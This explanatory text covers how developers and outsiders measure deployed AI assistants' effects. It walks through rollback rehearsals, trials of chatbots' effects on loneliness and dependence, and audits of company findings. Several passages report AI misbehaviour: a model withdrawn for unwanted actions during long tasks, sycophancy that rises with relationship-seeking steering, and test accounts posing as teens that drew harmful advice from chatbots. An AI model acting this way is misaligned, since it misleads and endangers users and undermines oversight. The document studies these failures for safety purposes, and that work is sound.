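A developer can rehearse going back to the old version at the 1 per cent stage by returning some of those users to it while nothing is wrong. It should measure how long the switch takes on every platform and check that the old version works with the current filters, tools and saved memories. It should also find out what happens to conversations already in progress, and whether enough computers are still set up to run the old version for everyone. At least one rehearsal should happen at night, with the deputy in charge.

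### Restoring access after a pause

After a pause, the developer has to decide when the system can return. OpenAI faced this decision with the long-running model it had withdrawn from a small group of its own staff. By then it had added new tests and a monitor for whole tasks, and had trained the model to forget instructions less often during long tasks.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. Staff also had better ways to inspect what the model was doing once they got it back. The monitor could pause a task and alert the user, who decided whether to continue. OpenAI made the safeguards cautious at first and later reduced needless interruptions.

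OpenAI sensibly tested the repair on known failures, then returned to a small release stage instead of a larger one. But the evidence that the repair worked is limited. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards caught, and it acknowledged that the model might not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. Safeguards also tend to do well on the failures they were built from. A developer can test them more fairly by withholding some recorded failures from the team that builds them and replaying those. It should also check how often users let a task continue after a correct alarm, because the user who decides whether to stop the task also wants it finished.

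## Measuring effects on users over weeks

Graders and stopping rules apply to what an assistant writes. The developer of the chat assistant might also worry that months of using an agreeable version make people lonelier, more dependent on it or worse at judging what is true. These changes happen in people's lives, and the logs record very little of them.

### Why logs cannot answer the question

A user who has stopped phoning her sister has no reason to tell the assistant. Even if she mentioned it, the developer would not know whether the assistant contributed, because people who are already struggling may use it more.

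Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others talk to the assistant for over an hour a day. These heavy users are 100 lonely people and 80 others, so 56 per cent of them are lonely, compared with 12 per cent of everyone else. Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the assistant in this example has no effect on anyone.

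Following the same people for months lets the developer compare each person with her earlier self. But a user whose marriage ends may become lonelier and talk to the assistant more in the same month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and some of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. However, the participants had chosen for themselves whether to have an AI companion, so some may have turned to the app because they were already losing touch with friends.

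### A trial with volunteers

To separate the assistant's effect from everything else, the developer needs volunteers, random assignment to a version, and the same measurements before and after. For the chat assistant, each volunteer could fill in a loneliness questionnaire and judge 20 claims, half of them false, with a search engine available. After four weeks with the old or the new version, she would repeat the questionnaire and judge 20 fresh claims. The developer would compare how many claims people judged correctly and how often they searched. Repeating the measurements a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

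The measurements at the start also make the trial more precise. If *d* is the smallest difference that matters, in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, the rule of thumb for A/B tests becomes *n* ≈ 16/*d*² people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes 1,600 people per group. If scores at the start and end correlate at *r*, adjusting for the start score multiplies this number by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 576.

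Someone also has to watch for distress during the trial. A button for reporting harm is useful, but a participant growing dependent on the assistant may see nothing to report. Short scheduled questionnaires can help identify such participants, if a qualified person reads the answers promptly and can contact them.

People who gain nothing from the trial's result should have the power to stop it. Many medical trials have an independent committee that sees each group's results as they arrive, while the researchers do not. The committee can end the trial if one group is doing clearly worse. It follows a rule that is set in advance and accounts for checking the results repeatedly. An ethics board's approval can't replace this, because the board decides before there are any results.

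### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT's effects on emotional well-being by analyzing logs of live use and running a trial in parallel. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the log analysis and compares it with the trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full.

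For the live part, AI classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers focused on people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk aloud with the model. They compared a random group of these users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. They also received 4,076 answers to a short survey.

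In the trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people by the end. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

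The first version of the paper reported that, for the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But the voices also changed how long people talked, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people with equal use therefore undoes part of the random assignment. Someone who talks for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but would be unusually keen in the text group, so people with equal use may differ in ways the questionnaires missed. The comparison also leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking.

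Fang and colleagues later revised the paper and now report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of condition. In the first version, this association was small. One standard deviation more daily use went with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 points more dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. People were randomly assigned a chatbot but chose how long to talk to it, so this association has the same weakness as the logs. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of people drawing firm conclusions from the findings about the effects of heavier use.

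The versions may still have differed in safety, even though the trial found no significant effects. Each of the three versions had about 327 participants, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD, or 0.13 SD if scores at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8. The trial could easily have missed an effect half that size. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

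| Question | Live use | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Do conversations by voice contain more emotional cues than those by text? | Yes, 3 to 10 times as many for most cues | No clear evidence that they do |
| Who has the most emotional conversations? | A small minority of heavy users | People who used the chatbot most, and people who were lonely at the start |
| Do heavy users fare worse? | Their conversations contained more signs of distress and dependence | Yes, they were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable |
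| Did the chatbot cause this? | The logs cannot show it | The assigned versions made no significant difference, and nobody assigned the amount of use |

The results from the logs and the trial differ mainly on voice. Phang and colleagues attribute this to self-selection, since people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. A developer with only the logs might have restricted the voice feature, and those people would probably have typed instead. But the trial may also have understated the effect of voice. Many participants had to discuss a set topic, nobody could choose their own voice, and most did little more than the required five minutes. Lonely users who pick a voice they like and talk to it late at night may react differently.

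The trial data also show that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. People who had little contact with others at the start tended to use the chatbot more, and heavier users tended to lose contact. Yet those who started with little contact gained some on average. Phang and colleagues suggest this is partly regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually low scores to score closer to average the next time, even without any intervention. A developer that enrolled only isolated people and had no comparison group could mistake this gain for a benefit of the chatbot.

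### Varying how much an AI seeks a relationship

The OpenAI and MIT trial compared whole products, which differed in many ways. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tried to vary one trait in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers worked at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

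The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. At a strength of +1, the model was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings and experiences. At −1, it was cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but steering was harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

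The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths between −1 and +1, to emotional topics or political ones, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

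People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but the advantage shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, participants became sadder at the end of each week's conversations, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. The effects were largest at a strength of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less.

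Participants' health did not change along with their attachment. The difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A fall of 0.05 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 48th, so the trial makes a large average effect over four weeks unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about vulnerable people. If the relationship-seeking versions made 2 per cent of people worse by 1 SD and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, which is well inside the interval.

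Emotional topics did have a small effect. People who discussed them ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group improved and the emotional group stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore think it more likely that emotional conversations failed to help than that they directly caused harm, though people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

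The researchers also looked for signs of individual dependence, which they defined as growing sadder about parting with the AI while liking it less. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. The pattern is based on participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI anyway.

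The steering vector probably changed more than one trait. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent across a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the users' attachment may therefore have come from the model agreeing with them rather than from its warmth. A developer could separate the two effects by also testing a version that is warm but willing to disagree.

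Smaller studies have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial of 120 severely lonely college students in which one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika under a detailed plan. The reported benefit is compatible with the larger trial's finding on average health, because these students started with much more loneliness to lose, and the plan itself may have helped. With 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.5 SD. A study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which Metko summarises in the newsletter BrainPost, found that AI was good at lifting people's mood immediately, but that human relationships reduced loneliness better over time. That fits the larger trial, in which the warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation, but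 this effect shrank over the month.

### A clinical assistant in working clinics

An assistant can also affect people through a professional who uses it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

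These outcomes are better than self-reports because someone else judged the work. But fewer errors don't prove that patients recovered sooner. And if the tool leads clinicians to write fuller notes, reviewers who rely on those notes may see better care than patients received. The number of visits also overstates the evidence, as the number of conversations does in an A/B test, because visits to the same clinician are correlated. If 100 clinicians each saw 400 patients and that correlation were 0.05, the 40,000 visits would contain about as much information as 1,900 independent ones.

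Penda's earlier tools show how much an assistant's effect depends on whether people use it. One tool used fixed decision trees to give reminders for some common conditions, but it could not cover the variety of cases clinicians saw. An early version based on a language model improved care in some ways, but Penda still had to find the right moments to interrupt clinicians without causing alert fatigue, where people ignore warnings because they get too many. If clinicians ignored a tool, a trial would find no effect, however good the tool's advice was. The developer should therefore measure use as well as outcomes, but still count every clinician in her assigned group, as in an A/B test.

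### What goes wrong in these trials

Dropout is the most serious problem in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, or 39 per cent. Some people left, and the researchers excluded others who missed three days in a row, sent too few messages or used the wrong mode. The chatbot a person was assigned can affect whether they leave or are excluded, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

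Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to the new version and only 390 finish, of whom 39, or 10 per cent, have become clearly lonelier. The share of all 1,000 who became lonelier could be anywhere from 3.9 per cent, if nobody who left did, to 64.9 per cent, if everyone who left did. With 900 finishers and the same 10 per cent, the range is 9 to 19 per cent. In Kirk's main trial, about 90 per cent of the people who entered finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Participants earned a fixed hourly wage and bonuses for completed weeks.

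In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to return and adjusted the results accordingly. This correction depends on assumptions about why people left, and nobody can fully check those assumptions from the answers of those who stayed. The researchers kept in the analysis 108 people who had given up chatbots, and counted their use as zero. A developer running a trial should do the same, and should pay people for the final questionnaire even if they stopped using the assistant in the first week.

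Most of the outcomes are also self-reported. Participants know roughly which kind of assistant they have, and a flattering one may make them feel better about their lives without changing anything else. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. About 44 per cent did, and the odds were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that politeness was not the only reason. But people with the coldest version also said goodbye surprisingly often, so on average this behaviour did not distinguish warm versions from cold ones.

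The timing of a questionnaire can hide an effect too. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot. If one version had made people dependent within days, the baseline would already have included part of that effect.

Paid volunteers rarely resemble the users who cause the most concern. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. More than 70 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. Among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, the most extreme had emotional cues in over half of their conversations. A developer can't ethically assign people to talk to an assistant for hours a day to see whether it harms them, but it can invite people who already do so and randomly give some of them a version it expects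 to be safer.

A model may be retired by the time a study's results appear. Fang and colleagues published their study of GPT-4o in March 2025, less than a year before OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT. Results can stay useful for longer if a study tests a trait at several strengths. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, and found that the typical 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.28. A developer could score its next model the same way and read the expected effect off the trial's curve. This assumes that equal scores have equal effects in different models, which developers would need to check with a new trial from time to time.

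### Offering a feature at random

Randomised encouragement falls between reading logs and running a full trial. The developer offers a feature or a reminder to a random half of users, who are free to ignore it. Because the offer is random, the developer can compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, regardless of what they did next.

Suppose the assistant has a daily time limit that users can switch on in the settings. The developer shows a random half of users a message about it. After four weeks, 30 per cent of that half use the limit, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Average loneliness, on the scale from 1 to 4, is 2.20 among those who saw the message and 2.21 among those who did not. The message changed what 20 per cent of users did, so if it worked only through the limit, the effect on those users was

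(2.20 − 2.21) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −0.05

The limit made them 0.05 points less lonely on average. Comparing people who use the limit with people who don't would be much less reliable, because people who choose a limit may already be worried about their use.

The division is valid only if the message affects loneliness through the limit alone. If the message also prompts some users to ring a friend without setting a limit, the estimate wrongly includes the effect of those calls. Suppose the calls lower average loneliness by 0.005 points across everyone who saw the message. The limit's real effect is then 0.025 points, half the estimate. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any such error by five, and the error grows if the message persuades fewer people to set a limit. The method also assumes that the message doesn't discourage anyone from setting a limit they would otherwise have set, and that one user's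 limit doesn't affect another user's loneliness.

Even when all this holds, the result applies only to people whom a message can persuade. If the heaviest users dismiss the message, the developer learns little about them and may need to offer them something stronger, such as a conversation with a trained adviser.

The method also needs far more people than a trial. If the standard deviation of loneliness is 0.77, as it was at the start of the OpenAI and MIT trial, detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 95,000 completed questionnaires in each group. A trial that gave the limit to everyone in one group and nobody in the other could detect the 0.05-point effect with about 3,800 questionnaires in each group. To get 95,000 when only one user in twenty answers, the developer has to include 1.9 million people in each group. It also has to check that the message did not change who answers.

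Consent is easier than in a trial that imposes a version on people, because everyone can decline the feature, and those who don't see the message can still find the feature in the settings. However, Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it. The developer can meet that standard by inviting users to join a study of how the assistant affects them and sending the message to a random half of those who accept. The developer should encourage only changes that it expects to help. For example, to learn whether heavy use makes people lonelier, it can encourage some heavy users to talk to the assistant less, but it should not encourage anyone to talk to the assistant more.

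## How outsiders can check a company's findings

Most published evidence about how people use AI assistants comes from the companies that sell them. The company holds the conversations, chooses what to count and decides whether to publish, so it can mislead readers without stating anything false. Suppose users open 1 per cent of conversations by stating a false belief, and the assistant endorses the belief in an eighth of those. The company can truthfully report a failure rate of 12.5 per cent or 0.125 per cent, depending on whether it divides by those conversations or by all conversations. Someone who reads only the announcement can't tell whether another definition would have changed the conclusion, or whether the company ran other tests and withheld unwelcome results.

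### Anthropic's pilot with three outside teams

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams ask their own questions about Claude's live traffic. The teams were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, an evaluation group. Stanford's and Oxford's questions each covered about 250,000 conversations from the Claude.ai website, and METR's covered about 250,000 from Claude Code. Claude answered the questions through Anthropic Insights, which groups conversations without showing them to anyone, and the teams received only the grouped results. In August, Anthropic published early findings and the grouped data, which anyone can reanalyse.

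In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford studied the work people give to Claude. They report that 56 per cent of the conversations they could assess involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or would have serious consequences if it went wrong. Users directed the work in 72 per cent of conversations, and something went wrong between user and assistant in about half. Most relevant to safety, people used Claude's output unchanged in 21 per cent of the least serious tasks but 13 per cent of the most serious. This suggests that people take more care when mistakes would be more serious, though the grouped data can't show whether their changes corrected any mistakes.

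Oxford's team found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. This correlation doesn't show whether Claude's behaviour caused the users' reactions. METR took Claude's guesses of how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, compared them with how long the tasks actually took, and found that newer models seemed to save more time. Claude's guesses correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. But if every guess were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the time saved would still be greatly overstated. Both teams' results are preliminary, and neither team had finished its full write-up when Anthropic described them.

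Anthropic's summary said that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. Readers can check this claim because Stanford published separately. Shao and colleagues report that 34 per cent of conversations contained no task to assess. The "over half" is 56 per cent of the remaining conversations, or about 37 per cent of all conversations.

Their paper also gives little evidence of how accurate the labels are. For each question, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the results with Claude's. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the team revised the instructions until all ten matched. Even ten correct labels out of ten on fresh conversations would leave room for an error rate of up to 26 per cent, and the team had used these same conversations to improve the instructions. The team then checked that the labels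 on 10,000 more conversations were well spread across the categories, but labels chosen at random would also do very well on that check.

### What Anthropic still controlled

Under its contracts, Anthropic could review the outside teams' work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that could help people break its rules, and to check the research for accuracy. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic read their drafts and asked them to correct some descriptions of its method. Before sharing any data, its staff read every group that Claude had formed from answers to open questions, and redacted or removed some of them.

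| Team | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These figures leave out one Oxford question, which Anthropic dropped because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It told the teams which groups it had changed and why.

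These percentages would matter little in a study of how people work, but they are large enough to include every case of a rare harm. Stanford's 4.28 per cent is about 10,700 conversations, whereas a harm that occurs in 0.1 per cent of conversations would appear in only 250. Anthropic could have withheld all 250, especially if the harm involved evading a safeguard. It had a good reason not to publish working methods of attack, but it could have released the number of successful attacks.

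Anthropic also controlled everything that came before the results. It chose partners it already knew, decided which traffic was eligible, drew the samples, ran the tool and paid for the runs. Its lawyers and privacy staff had to approve the final questions, and its own research team made the final decision on what data to share. An outside team could interpret the counts differently from Anthropic, but it could not read conversations to check the counts. The pilot also did not let anyone assign users to different versions of Claude, so it could not test whether a change made people safer.

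Anthropic let outsiders test its privacy protections. It gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks, the grouped data and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description included some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to prevent this by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a group. That will make the data safer to share but less useful for finding rare harm. If the minimum were 500 users, for example, a harm that affected 250 people in the sample could not form its own group.

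### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check more if they work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission.

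An earlier METR project shows a limit of this approach. In November, METR used internal data and staff interviews to report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) records that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is better than trusting Anthropic because METR has less to lose from a bad result, but they still can't repeat the analysis.

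### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can run a deployment simulation on public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. They compared how often the models misbehaved in these replies with how often they did in real use.

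Estimates from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time. An outsider who relied on it would do better than chance but still pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

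Suppose an outsider uses WildChat to check a company's claim that its chat assistant endorses false beliefs in fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations, and estimates the rate at 0.15 per cent. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 2.44 in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.37 per cent, so the result wouldn't refute the claim. An estimate of 2 per cent, however, would be a good reason to ask the company for its own figures.

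Outsiders would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI did. They usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance. Outsiders also lack the company's software for reproducing its product. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, because people wrote its messages to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that a similar public collection would work for agents.

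### Test accounts that pose as users

Researchers can also open an account, pretend to be a certain kind of user and record the replies. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, invented three 13-year-olds with different problems and wrote 20 prompts for each to send to ChatGPT. About half of the replies were harmful (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis. AI Gave Them Harmful Advice*). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with multi-step adversarial scenarios based on the harms listed in a proposed Canadian law. It used the public apps rather than the underlying models, so the results included the effects of each company's filters and instructions.

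In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had used hundreds of contractors to test its rivals' chatbots. The Next Web summarises the investigation in *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. The contractors opened accounts under false names, with birth dates that made them under 18, and sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. Many described a child in crisis, such as a girl who wanted to hide an eating disorder from her parents. The project was still active in April 2026, and Meta had not told any of the three companies about it.

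Meta called testing competitors' chatbots "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it did not train its own models on the results. Character.AI said the project had broken its terms of service. OpenAI, whose terms forbid uninvited safety tests, said it was looking into the project. Google had not approved the tests and could not tell from the available information whether they broke its terms, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, thought a long project with fake children's accounts went beyond normal evaluation, and that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

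Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini* notes that the documents WIRED saw did not show how Meta used the replies, or whether it used them at all, so Meta's motive is hard to judge. Whatever the motive, the secrecy reduced the project's value for safety, because the rivals could not fix dangerous replies they didn't know about. The work also had risks for the contractors. Some feared that a chatbot's reply might leave them in possession of child sexual abuse material, although two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the prompts were legal.

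Meta had viewed such tests less favourably when it was the subject. In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters posing as minors got its chatbots to have sexual conversations. Meta called the report "manipulative and unrepresentative" of how most people use AI companions, according to Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*. The complaint about representativeness had some merit, and it applies equally to Meta's own tests.

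How often a harm occurs depends on how often people make a certain kind of request and how often the system answers it badly:

share of conversations with harm = share with the request × chance of a harmful reply

A researcher with a test account can measure only how often the assistant gives a harmful reply to the prompts the researcher wrote. Suppose it does so for half of a researcher's prompts about self-harm. If 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations contains such a request, about 5,000 people a day get a harmful reply. If only 1 in a million does, about 5 people a day get one. The researcher would see the same result in both cases. The rate may also be different for real users, who write less clearly than researchers and may reveal their age or their distress only after many messages.

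Outsiders posing as users can still answer some questions. One confirmed reply containing a certain kind of advice refutes a claim that the system never gives it. Outsiders can also send the same prompts to two products to see which handles them better, and send them again after an update to see whether a repair worked.

Secret testing can also distort the tested company's measurements. If a third of Meta's 45,000 prompts had reached the chat assistant in one week as separate conversations, they would have made up about 0.02 per cent of its traffic. A developer counting children in crisis would have recorded a false rise of that size, and its staff might have tried to find children who did not exist. Researchers can prevent this by giving the company a list of their test accounts after the test. In return, the company should promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Otherwise,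 terms like OpenAI's may deter independent researchers more than they deter a large competitor.

### Donated conversations and legal powers

Users can give researchers copies of their own chats, and European data protection law entitles them to a copy of their personal data. Donated chats contain real requests and whole conversations, and researchers can ask the donors what happened afterwards. But people choose whether to donate and may remove the chats that embarrass them most. Donated chats may also contain private details about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

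A donated sample also contains less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 people each donate 100 conversations, and the correlation between conversations by the same person is 0.1, the 100,000 conversations provide about as much information as 9,200 independent ones. At a harm rate of 0.08 per cent, 9,200 conversations would include only about seven cases. Donation is therefore better suited to showing how a harm develops over a long conversation than to measuring how common it is.

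Regulators can demand records that a company would rather not share. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI and child safety that covers Meta, OpenAI and Google, among others. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But a regulator has to know what to ask for, and it may have to keep the answers confidential.

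Regulators could get more from these powers by starting with what outsiders have found. If researchers show that an assistant answers half of their prompts about self-harm badly, a regulator can ask the developer how many such requests the assistant receives and how it replied to a random sample of them. The regulator would then know what share of conversations include such a request, which a test account can't measure.

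### What a published test must disclose

Whichever route outsiders take, they can judge a company's live test only if the company describes it fully. The table shows what the developer of the chat assistant could publish about a two-week A/B test.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new version endorses users' false beliefs in at most 0.02 percentage points more conversations than the old one. The developer registered this before the test. |
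| Sample | 5 per cent of eligible users on each version, chosen at random, with about 7 million conversations per group |
| Exclusions | Minors, business customers, deleted chats and users who opted out, with the share of traffic that each exclusion removed |
| Grader accuracy | For each version, the share of harmful conversations caught and of harmless ones wrongly flagged, and how many human labels these figures rest on |
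| Stopping rule | Two full weeks, or immediate rollback after one confirmed case of advice to stop a needed medicine. If the result is inconclusive, users keep the old version. |
| Results, including unwelcome ones | A rise of 0.010 points, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.022. This is inconclusive, so the old version stayed. The new version also disputed true claims more often. |

A developer that gave only the headline could have reported "no significant increase in false beliefs". That would be true, since the interval includes zero, but readers would not know that the version had failed the developer's own standard for release.

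Before a test begins, the company should file a dated copy of its hypothesis and stopping rule somewhere it can't alter them, or readers have to take its word that it chose them before seeing the results. It should also register every test it starts, including those it later abandons. Otherwise, it could test a useless safeguard ten times and publish only the one test in which the safeguard seemed, by chance, to work.

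Williams and colleagues come close to this standard. They registered three hypotheses, listed the kinds of traffic they left out, and reported that the data did not support one hypothesis and that one forecast was 21 times too low. By contrast, OpenAI announced a 65 per cent fall in unsatisfactory mental health replies without giving the rate before or after.

Privacy rarely justifies leaving out any of these items, because none of them reveals what a user wrote. Secrecy is easier to justify for a filter against deliberate attacks, since a list of the requests it misses would help attackers. The company can then publish the overall error rates and show the details to an evaluator who is free to say publicly whether the details support the company's claim.
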